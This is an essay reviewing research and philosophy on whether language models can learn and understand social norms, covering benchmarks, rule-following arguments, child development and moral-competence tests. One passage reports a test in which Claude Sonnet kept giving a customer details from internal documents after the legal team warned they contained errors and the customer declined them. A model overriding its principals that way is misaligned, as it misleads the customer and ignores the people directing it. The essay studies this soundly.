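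Language models given only human-written captions of the videos best predicted each rating of actions and social features. Image models were best only for spatial features, such as the distance between people. None of the ratings concerned norms, so ignorance of norms can't explain the result. The caption writers had already done the difficult work of recognising, for example, that two people were arguing. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that vision models miss cues people use, such as where someone is looking and whether bodies touch.

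*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a small study, supports the same conclusion. It presented stories about five norms, including littering and knocking, as text and as pictures. Every model tested did better with text. Praise for someone who had followed a norm seemed hard to recognise in a picture, although such reactions are among the best evidence an observer has that a norm exists.

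*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice norms while doing something else. Each of its 550 simulated first-person scenes gave the model an ordinary goal, such as reaching the other side of a road. The model could reach the goal while either following or breaking an unstated norm, such as using the crosswalk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned actions that reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Stating the rule in the instructions raised this to 63.8%. The share of trials in which the models stayed out of private rooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3%.

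Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help.

| Help given | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

A description of the objects that mentioned no norm worked almost as well as the rule, so Gemini must have already learned most of these norms. It could probably identify the objects too, since each scene came with a second image that labelled them. It mainly failed to connect an object, such as a closed door or someone else's bag, to its task. The description was a strong hint because the person who wrote it had already picked out the objects that mattered. The database norms may have been less useful because nobody checked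 whether they were relevant to the scene. The models may also have treated the stated goal as their whole task, in which case some of the failures came from putting that goal ahead of the norms.

Other researchers attribute more of the models' failures to gaps in their knowledge of norms. For *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) collected 3,272 pairs of images, most of them computer-generated, about norms in 16 countries. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. A model had to classify each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and got credit for a pair only if both answers were right. Random guessing would succeed on 11% of pairs, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 25.3%.

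GPT-5.2 got 22.7% of the pairs right from the images and 45.3% from written descriptions of them, so much of its trouble lay in seeing or noticing. But it still failed on more than half of the pairs with the descriptions, and Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the greater barrier. The models also did worst on countries in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which suggests gaps in their knowledge. Some of the remaining errors may come from the categories. For example, holding chopsticks while reaching for food counted as neutral, though it could equally count as following the norm.

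On its face, *EgoNormia* is the strongest evidence that models lack norm knowledge. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote its 1,853 questions about first-person videos, and each question offers five possible next actions. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. After reading the models' reasoning on 100 questions, Rezaei and colleagues attributed over 70% of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception.

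That division is doubtful because they list misinterpreting the situation as a cause separate from perception. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. It misread what people were doing, but the norm it applied would have been reasonable in a gym.

Some of the official answers are also questionable. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review them, and the reviewers frequently disagreed. In a scene with a lawn mower, the official answer concerned a later clean-up and ignored the immediate danger. When two of their own annotators worked independently on the same clips, agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which was best. A model that fails to pick the official best action may therefore have picked another sensible one. Li and colleagues also asked 12 models to propose and justify their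 own actions. The models often proposed plausible actions and mentioned relevant facts, but struggled to connect each action to the facts and reasons that supported it.

Replacing the images in *NormViz* with written descriptions doubled GPT-5.2's score, but replacing the videos in *EgoNormia* with descriptions cut GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 21.0%. This is probably because a description helps if its writer has already noticed what is socially important in the scene. The *NormViz* descriptions were the instructions used to produce or find the images, so they named the crucial detail, such as chopsticks standing upright in rice. The *EgoNormia* descriptions were written by another model that didn't know what would matter.

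Even with a complete written description of a scene, it can be unclear which norm applies. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) presents SNIC, a test of 9,000 scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request, such as asking for "the mug" when there are clean and dirty ones. If the speaker is cooking, she presumably wants a clean mug, and if she is washing up, a dirty one. GPT-4.1 chose the intended object in 57.0% of the scenes from the description alone, and in 59.6% when a formal version of the scene was added. When it also received a list of the norms, it scored 99.6%.

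Abrams and colleagues infer that models know little about implicit norms of this kind, but people didn't do obviously better. Across the 51 scenes used as the basis for the test, only about half of the human responses picked just the intended object. About another third picked it along with other objects, which the instructions allowed. The list of norms may have helped GPT-4.1 mainly by revealing which interpretation the researchers had in mind.

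People probably learn what to notice through experience. Someone who has walked in on a stranger changing clothes will pay attention to closed doors. But a system can learn some of this without a body. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on generated pictures paired with short texts that identified the relevant evidence and the norm. With this model's advice, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes, up from 21.6%. Yerukola and colleagues trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen on 64,000 generated images with explanations, based on norms taken from web text. This raised its score from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash.

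## Telling a norm from a regularity

The small models learned to spot norms in pictures with the help of a text explaining the norm in each training picture. Without such a text, a learner who watches people use a crosswalk still has to work out whether they have to use it. According to a long-standing objection, statistics can't settle this because they describe only what people do and say, while a norm concerns what people ought to do.

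### Forty shouts in church

Two towns could each have a corpus in which "shout" and "church" share 40 windows where chance predicts 2, the same counts as "whisper" and "church" in the earlier example. In one town, worshippers shout "Amen" throughout the sermon. In the other, parents tell their children not to shout in church, and the priest complains about a man who did. The pointwise mutual information is 4.3 in both, so it doesn't distinguish the town that welcomes shouting from the one that forbids it.

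Rarity also doesn't show that an act breaks a norm. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, point out that people seldom pick their noses or sing the Champagne Aria from *Don Giovanni* at the dinner table. Only nose-picking breaks a norm, but someone who had merely never seen either act couldn't tell which one does.

Counting "don't" as a third word would help a little. It might appear in 30 of the second town's 40 windows and only 3 of the first's. But "Don't be shy, shout in church" also contains "don't", and only a learner that uses word order can tell it from a prohibition. Given "He shouted during the sermon, and", a language model trained on the first town's texts should favour "the others shouted back", while one trained on the second town's should favour "his wife pulled him down by the sleeve".

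So the objection, at least in this simple form, holds for counts of word pairs but not for sequences. A philosopher can still argue that the second model has only learned another regularity, that pulled sleeves tend to follow shouts. It isn't obvious how adding more regularities could ever make the shout a mistake.

### Plus, quus and leap-year Sundays

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in his remarks on rule-following in *Philosophical Investigations*. Suppose someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If her rule is "add 2", then 12 is the correct continuation and 13 is an error. But those five numbers also fit many other rules, including some that make 13 the correct continuation.

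Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in 1982 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains in detail. A woman who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have said 5, suggesting that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums are consistent with both meanings.

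She can't answer by trying to remember more, because the sceptic already grants her perfect knowledge of everything she has done and thought. If she cites the general instruction she learned at school, the sceptic reinterprets its words in the same way. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125, but she has no dispositions for numbers too large for her to handle, and another version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what she will say, whereas meaning addition should determine what she ought to say. Philosophers still argue about whether meaning involves an "ought" of this kind. Kripke found the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to keep talking about meaning without the facts the sceptic had asked for.

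The same argument applies to manners. Someone born in 2005 may have gone to church every Sunday of her life and never heard anyone shout. Her experience fits the rule "Never shout in church", but it fits the rule "Never shout in church, except when 29 February falls on a Sunday" equally well, since that last happened in 2004 and won't happen again until 2032.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom turned this kind of argument against the idea that correct behaviour is simply regular behaviour. Any finite run of behaviour fits many regularities, so whatever a person does next will continue some of them and break others. If a man shouts next Sunday, he breaks the pattern of always being silent but keeps to the pattern of being silent only until next Sunday. To call his shout a mistake, one has to decide which pattern he ought to have followed, and the past behaviour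 doesn't determine that.

Brandom thought that norms arise from people treating one another's acts as correct or incorrect. This only partly helps, because frowns and punishments are also behaviour, and a finite run of them fits many rules too. People can also punish the wrong person, so Brandom allowed that reactions can themselves be correct or incorrect. Critics object that reactions described without normative words leave the norm undetermined, while describing them with normative words seems to assume what he set out to explain. His defenders reply that this circularity is harmless.

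### A problem for everyone

If this argument showed that a language model can't learn a norm, it would also show that a child can't. She too has heard a finite number of sums and attended a finite number of church services. Growing up among churchgoers doesn't exempt her from the argument, and neither does having a mind, because Kripke's sceptic counts her thoughts as evidence along with her behaviour. People do follow rules, so something must make this possible despite finite evidence, and the argument doesn't show that models lack it.

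Statistics bear on how a newcomer learns the town's rule, but not on what makes it the town's rule. A learner that prefers simple rules will never take the leap-year exception seriously, and will usually be right not to. But its preference doesn't explain why the simple rule is the one in force, which is why Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to the sceptic.

Wittgenstein stressed that people with similar training apply what they learned to new cases in similar ways. A child who has learned to add small numbers goes on to add large ones much as her teacher would. Researchers can test whether a model also extends norms as people do. On the evidence so far, models do this well for unfamiliar American scenes but much less well when the norms must be extended from one country to another. A model that has agreed with people in every case so far could still disagree with them on the next one,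 but so could a person.

### What follows a breach

Texts also describe what happens after people break a rule. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) recommends defining normativity through behaviour, namely compliance, enforcement and commentary. She thinks defining norms as rules in people's heads prejudges what psychologists are trying to find out, since nobody knows what form a mental rule takes when it isn't a sentence. Her definition suits a learner that has only text, since commentary and much enforcement consist of words.

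Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages in which someone shouts during a quiet church service and 100 in which a guest sings an aria at dinner. In 70 of the church passages, somebody shushes the shouter, apologises for him or makes an excuse. That happens in only 5 of the dinner passages, where the other guests mostly laugh or clap. Both acts are rare and attract attention, but a model that predicts these reactions has learned to tell a forbidden act from a surprising one. The excuses are especially useful because "He's a little deaf, poor man" makes sense only if shouting needed an excuse, and it also shows that deafness can count as one.

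This links an act to a setting and to the response that people there consider fitting, so it goes beyond the moral direction in embeddings, which only runs from good words to bad ones. It doesn't show that the congregation is right to object, but Bicchieri's definition doesn't require them to be right, because it mentions only facts about what people know, expect and prefer. An atheist anthropologist can establish that a village forbids shouting in its church without concluding that anyone ought to keep quiet there. Similarly, a learner can find out which norms a community has even if statistics can't yield an "ought".

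### How people get from "is" to "ought"

People readily treat regularities as rules, and they start young. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways. When Hibbles ate red berries and Glerks ate purple ones, for example, most children between 3 and 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the youngest were especially likely to say so. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* extended this work to mainland China, using behaviours such as listening to different kinds of music, and found the tendency there too, with some variation. Heyes mentions studies in which three-year-olds protested, "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet failed to copy an adult.

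Tworek and Cimpian describe the validity of this inference as uncertain at best. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, link it to a bias toward explaining a custom by the nature of the things involved. For example, people tend to think that lovers give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, and overlook history and advertising. That explanation makes it easy to conclude that giving roses is good. A learner without this bias would be less like a person but might make fewer mistakes about which customs are norms.

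Children also respond to how people talk about an activity. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* separates a norm's generality (it applies to everyone in the group) from its force (members want others to follow it and will enforce it). It cites studies in which children copied an adult's way of making a necklace more faithfully when the adult's wording presented it as a convention rather than as a means to an end. The children saw the same thing in both cases, so they could only have learned which it was from the words.

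Once learners know that a rule exists, statistics can help them work out whom it covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants from two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule". Participants then judged whether the rule against ribbons also applied to the other group and to a visitor called a Zorg.

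When all the offenders come from one group, they are stronger evidence for a rule covering only that group if the group is small. Statisticians call this the size principle. Suppose the island has 20 Glerks, 7 of them with ribbons, and 80 Hibbles, 28 of them with ribbons. If the rule covers everyone, each randomly chosen offender has a 1 in 5 chance of being a Glerk. The chance that four offenders are all Glerks is then (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, if the same islander can be chosen twice. If the rule covers only Glerks, all four are certain to be Glerks, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 625 to 1. If Glerks made up 80% of the island, the same evidence would favour it by only about 2.4 to 1.

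| Target group's share of the island | Odds favouring a narrow rule | Trials applying the rule only to that group | Trials applying it to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% | 37% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% | 44% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 19% | 71% |

People's judgments moved in the predicted direction, but not nearly as far as the odds did. Someone calculating the odds without bias would have been almost certain of the narrow rule in the first case. Partington and colleagues conclude that people lean towards inclusive rules. The percentages leave out the 12% of adult trials with answers too inconsistent to classify. In a second study, with 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds used the group sizes much as adults did, while the five- and six-year-olds applied the rule broadly whatever the sizes were.

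Shaun Nichols, who co-wrote the study, applies this kind of reasoning more widely in his book *Rational Rules* (2021). He argues that people acquire much of their moral knowledge by sensible inference from limited examples. For instance, children mostly hear about people who did something wrong, and rarely about people who let something bad happen. This would be a suspicious coincidence if the rules covered both, so children conclude that the rules apply mainly to actions.

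In the island study, equal shares of both groups wore ribbons, so the islanders' behaviour gave no hint of a rule. The prohibition came from the label and only its scope came from the statistics, so the study doesn't show anyone getting an "ought" from frequencies alone. A corpus can provide both the prohibition and its scope, since people write "you can't do that here" about particular acts by particular people.

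Endress and Ahmed came closer to testing frequency alone. Their 144 participants read about Noah, a traveller who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of a story, he sees the same woman in sunglasses at the bus stop every day, and in the other he sees a different woman in sunglasses each day. He makes ten observations in both versions. Participants thought the behaviour more common when ten people did it than when one person did it ten times (average ratings of 0.71 against 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also thought the locals would find it more acceptable (0.72 against 0.62). Participants' own moral views differed less between the versions (0.64 against 0.61), and the difference was clear only for neutral acts such as wearing sunglasses.

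This points to a weakness of simple word counts, which treat ten sentences about one woman exactly like ten sentences about ten women. One scandal repeated on a thousand websites can outweigh a habit that a hundred people mention once. A model that processes whole passages can detect when their sentences are about the same person, but it can't reliably detect when separate documents are. The experiment also concerned what people may do. Seeing ten women in sunglasses suggests that wearing them is acceptable in that city, not that it is required.

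The participants in these experiments were readers or onlookers. Noah's cities don't exist, and nobody in the island study could put on a ribbon and see what happened. A few sentences or a short video were still enough for participants to form views about what the locals would accept. But they had lived under other norms all their lives, so their success doesn't show that reading would be enough for someone who had never done anything else.

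### People as pattern completers

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people choose what to do roughly as a language model continues a text. A person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The person then does what they predicted.

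In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering a ban on eating apples would affect her more strongly, and the ban would come to mind in many other situations involving apples, whereas Bob's request matters only in this one. If there is a plate instead of a banana, she doesn't need a reminder that plates are inedible, because long experience has built this into the way she completes patterns.

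In this theory, people do not try to maximise a built-in quantity such as pleasure or profit. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but they treat social rewards and punishments as information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister doesn't hear the remark or suffer from it. They define behaviour as normative if a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it among people who are mostly strangers to one another.

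If they are right, the complaint that a language model "only completes patterns" doesn't distinguish it from a person. A reader would also learn from a written rebuke much of what a bystander learns from overhearing one. But their theory models people on language models from the outset, so it can't count as independent evidence that the two are alike. They concede that theories based on rational choice explain many of the same facts, and their case for their own theory is that it is simpler. Its simplicity is debatable, since the theory starts with adults who have already absorbed a culture and explains little about how children absorb one.

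The theory also makes it hard to tell a norm from a regularity. Leibo and colleagues formally define a sanction as any socially caused information that makes a previously favoured act less likely than its alternative. Bob would then be sanctioning apple-eating if he mentioned that the apples had worms. They add that a sanction conveys approval or disapproval, and that people learn from their community what counts as either. This excludes Bob's remark, but it relies on the community's sense of what disapproval is, much as Brandom relied on reactions that are themselves correct or incorrect.

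The theory also leaves the difference between readers and participants in place. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. They think implicit norms guide most social behaviour and that people acquire them through repeated experience. They also assume that a model trained on enough of a culture's text is a good stand-in for what its adults share. This assumption is in tension with their view of implicit norms, because norms that are hard to put into words are the most likely to be missing from text.

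### Settling for enough

Experiments by Spencer Caplan, Douglas Guilbeault and Charles Yang suggest that people stop weighing the evidence surprisingly early. In their name game, players suggested names for a stranger's face, and pairs won a reward if their names matched. Levitt (2026) reports in *The secret to human 'brilliance' that AI just can't match* that groups of 24, 48 and 96 people each settled on a single name within 20 to 30 rounds.

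The researchers explained the players' choices with a formula that Yang had developed for how children learn grammar. Yang (2018), in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it as follows. A learner who has met N cases adopts a general rule if the number of exceptions, e, is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

A learner who has seen 10 cases tolerates up to 4 exceptions (10/2.3), and one who has seen 100 tolerates up to 21. The share of exceptions allowed is larger in small samples, so a beginner can commit to a rule after seeing few cases. In the name game, players at first chose names roughly in proportion to how often they had come up. Once enough of their recent partners agreed, they settled on one name.

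According to Penn Today, the formula predicted a player's next choice correctly nearly 9 times out of 10. A model in which players copied their latest partner was right about 8 times out of 10, and one in which they chose the most frequent name was right about 6. According to the abstract published with the code for *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions*, the threshold also did better than Bayesian inference, which is a difficulty for the rational-learning account. But the two tasks were very different. Participants in the island study judged the scope of a rule they knew existed, and a majority there can consist of individuals who each settled on one answer.

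Guilbeault told Levitt that such leaps from confusion to understanding are what set human intelligence apart from machines. The experiments don't establish this, because they compared people with simple models of human learning, not with language models. A neural network can also learn to change its answer abruptly at a threshold. Leibo and colleagues describe sensitivity to convention as a form of pattern completion in which every extra precedent keeps shifting behaviour a little, and the results do count against that account.

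The game also involved a convention in Bicchieri's sense, not a social norm. Players who chose an unpopular name lost points, but others would not say they had done anything wrong. So the threshold may explain when people decide that a practice is what their group does, without explaining how they come to think that people should follow it.

If the threshold account is right, a newcomer needs only a few dozen encounters to learn a local convention, and a reader should be able to learn it from a few dozen honest reports of such encounters. Unlike a reader's choices, each player's choice was also evidence for somebody else. When a quarter of the group were fake players who kept using a different name, everyone else eventually switched to it.

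## What it takes to understand a norm

A newcomer to a library may notice that people frown at loud talk but not know why they object to it. She knows that talking loudly is inappropriate there, and she could predict roughly how people would rate it in a survey. But she would have to guess whether she may hum, or talk when the room is empty.

### Six abilities

In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills proposed that understanding why an act is right or wrong consists largely of abilities. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists six. Someone who understands why a moral claim p is true believes p, believes that q is the reason for it, and has the six abilities in the table below. The right-hand column applies them to a library, where p is the claim that talking loudly in the reading room is inappropriate, and q is the fact that other readers are trying to concentrate.

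| Ability | In the library |
|---|---|
| Follow someone's explanation of p | She sees the librarian's point about the other readers |
| Explain p in her own words | She can tell a child why they have to whisper |
| Conclude p from q | She sees people concentrating and lowers her voice, though there is no sign |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | She works out that she shouldn't chat outside an exam hall |
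| Give q when told p | She hears only that the room is silent and can say why |
| Give the reason in a similar case | She can say what a train's quiet carriage is for |

Hills distinguishes understanding why from merely knowing why. A reader might repeat the librarian's explanation correctly and then hum while he reads, because she only mentioned talking. He knows the reason but can't yet apply it to humming. Hills also discusses Peter, from an example by the philosopher Karen Jones, who sincerely opposes sexism and recognises blatant cases. He can sometimes see a subtler case when somebody explains it, but he is bad at spotting the next one.

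Hills compares understanding to knowing how to ride a bike, because people usually have to practise and can't just take someone's word for it. A language model learns mainly from text, but its training is closer to practice than to hearing the answer. The model has to continue a vast number of explanations, and the training procedure corrects it each time.

Hills was writing about morality, where q is what makes the act wrong. For social norms, q has to be a reason in a looser sense. Silence in a library has an obvious purpose, but the Japanese aversion to serving four of something exists because the word for "four" can sound like the word for "death". A guest who knows this can still work out that four cups would make a poor present. For other norms, the only reason anyone can give is that people here expect the behavior, so understanding the norm is mostly a matter of knowing what they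 expect and how they will react.

### Understanding without explanations

Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong, and that grasping a reason is a way of knowing it. On this view, the humming reader would understand the norm a little, and the librarian would understand it better. This dispute matters less than it seems for testing a model. A model that can recite a reason may only be repeating a phrase, so evidence that it knows the reason would have to come from the same abilities that would show understanding.

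In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has tried to revise for an exam beside two chatting strangers may grasp the point of the library's rule in a way the list doesn't cover. Sliwa still treats understanding as an ability, but she means the broader ability to know right from wrong.

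In *Stupid Goodness*, Cullity raises a different difficulty. His title comes from *Paradise Lost*, in which Satan is for a moment "stupidly good", responding admirably to reasons he couldn't put into words. Cullity thinks this happens in real life too, within limits. It is certainly common with norms. Most people stand at the right distance from a stranger but could say little about why that distance is right. If they understand the norm, understanding doesn't require the three abilities that involve giving explanations.

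People often find it easier to act appropriately than to explain why, while fluent explanation is one of the things language models do best. A test that relies on explanations will therefore overrate the models and may underrate people who know how to behave.

One can also object that a system might do all six things and understand nothing, like Searle's man in the room who answers questions in Chinese. Hills can reply that a system that has only memorised answers will fail on new cases, so it never had the abilities. If the system could handle any new case, the objector has to say what it still lacks, such as reference or experience. In both cases, researchers need a way to tell an ability from a good imitation of one.

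### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 *Nature* article on how to evaluate moral competence in language models, Julia Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe it as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but lacks stable commitments. Haas and colleagues distinguish performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

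Better answers to familiar questions can't separate the two. According to Libert and colleagues, the standard that Haas and colleagues set is that a competent model has stable commitments and recognises when to set them aside. In the library, it should still disapprove of loud talk if someone rewords the question or changes the colour of the chairs, but not if the person is shouting that the building is on fire.

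Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early example of strong performance. Given a description of an act, it returned a short moral verdict. Its training material included Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 collection that pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb, many of which use phrases such as "it is rude to". In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) grant that Delphi modelled common moral intuitions well but deny that this is moral reasoning. They compare it to a system that predicts how people answer mathematics questions, which would reproduce popular mistakes such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

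The comparison is weaker for norms, because a community can hardly be wrong about what it finds rude. But a model can do well on one set of questions without perfectly predicting the community's judgements. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, in which language models outscored people on ethics datasets but made basic errors that people rarely make. Rewording a question without changing its moral content could also reverse the models' answers.

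Much newer models still have this weakness. Libert and colleagues gave nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three scripted jobs that each ended in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had already declined it because of her budget. They wrote each dilemma in five ways and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. In the upgrade dilemma, the levels ranged from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

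The models responded to the factors that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the cheapest upgrade 96% of the time and the most expensive 2% of the time. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, the choices either stayed the same or shifted fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. But the models also responded to wording. At a single level of seriousness, rewording changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models it did so by more than 50 points in at least one job.

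Some models also kept to a commitment they should have dropped. When a customer of a financial firm asked about its data policy, Claude Sonnet insisted on giving details from internal documents, even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online.

Three scripted jobs are a small sample, and Libert and colleagues didn't test people on them. Choosing differently on different occasions doesn't always show a lack of understanding, since both options were defensible, but a choice that depends on the phrasing is stronger evidence of one.

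In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. If a model weighs principles against one another, its choices should fit a ranking, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A should be worse than C. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, most of them only loosely. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that people have this weakness too.

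When Wasson and colleagues averaged all of a model's choices, however, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with the same top and bottom as most people's. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might have done better if they had been allowed to reason. Still, averaging a model's answers over different questions before comparing them with people's can be misleading.

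### Noticing the reason

Each of Hills's six abilities starts from a given explanation, reason or judgement. A person in a real library has to pick out the reason herself from a scene that also contains irrelevant details, such as radiators and umbrellas. Kilov and colleagues argue that most tests of moral reasoning don't require this. The writer of a test case has already left out whatever doesn't matter and described the rest in words such as "steal" or "lie", which make clear what is at stake.

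To find out how much this helps, they ran two experiments. In the first, six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published moral scenarios. They listed the relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and rated each model as at least as good as the public on all five tasks.

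The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. It added answers from professional philosophers and had 586 new judges. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered.

Kilov and colleagues report the results as scores, β, with the public at 0. A score implies that judges would prefer a model's answer to a person's with probability

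1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude's score for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, a real but moderate decline that lowered its chance of winning from about 53% to 41%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people on the new stories, and Gemini was better than people at saying what further information it needed.

The noise may explain only part of the decline. The models' training data could have included the published scenarios, but not the new ones. The comparison was also demanding, since the researchers used only the best human answer to each story. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the public, which might mean that ordinary people reason just as well about such cases, or that the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning. The models date from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed.

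Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since argued that such tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Even strong models satisfied only about 60% to 75% of the checklists when they wrote free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the checklists themselves for 100 dilemmas. The checklists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

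They also found that 44% of the philosophers' items broke MoReBench's own rule that an item should not depend on one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these items, the average score of 13 models on their original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some increase was inevitable because more general items are easier to satisfy, but the models had evidently lost marks for omitting points that a good answer could do without.

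This is good evidence that models can name the considerations relevant to a described dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they can tell which ones matter most, because a long list will include most of what anyone else thought of. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task is probably too easy to measure depth of understanding.

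The two studies are compatible. A model may be able to list every reason for silence in a library and still miss, in a page of description, a reader with her hands over her ears. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on checklists and fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

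### Who may tell whom to be quiet

Understanding the library's norm also involves knowing what happens when somebody breaks it. A friend can tell the talker to shut up, and a librarian can ask him to leave. A stranger across the room will probably sigh and do nothing, and if she shouts at him, she breaks a norm herself. A norm about how to react to a violation is called a metanorm.

Bicchieri's definition explains why knowing how people enforce a norm is part of understanding it. Compliance depends on what people expect of one another, and some people comply only if they also think that someone may punish or reward them. If nobody ever reproached a loud talker, those people would start talking, the rest would see fewer readers keeping quiet, and the norm might break down. Someone who knew the rule but didn't know how people enforce it couldn't foresee this. But the definition doesn't require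 punishment in every case, so a learner who is wrong about sanctions may still know that a norm exists while misjudging what sustains it.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues tested whether language models can predict these reactions. They took 450 norm violations from Social Chemistry 101, including one by a man who wears his friend's and brother's underwear. They asked 871 Americans what the offender and various observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they should do. The options ranged from praise and inaction to gossip, avoidance, confrontation and reporting the offender to an authority. The respondents expected the reaction to depend heavily on who was watching.

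| Observer | Confronts the offender | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 35% | 22% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 12.5% | 38% |
| Stranger | 8% | 60% |

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none. Their predictions about behaviour were least accurate for strangers, who mostly do nothing. The three open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66%. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The closed models correctly predicted more inaction from strangers than from friends.

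The models also underpredicted some of the gentler reactions. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected in an offender's family and close friends, but only 4% to 11% of those that the models predicted. Such shame can lead a brother to apologise to the host or have a quiet word with the offender later. A model that misses it will predict condemnation when those close to the offender may try to put things right.

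Rai and colleagues suggest that text may over-represent outrage, post-training may reward decisive answers, or safety policies may push models towards condemnation. Reporting bias makes the first explanation plausible, since people are unlikely to write about a stranger who says nothing. But Rai and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they couldn't separate the causes.

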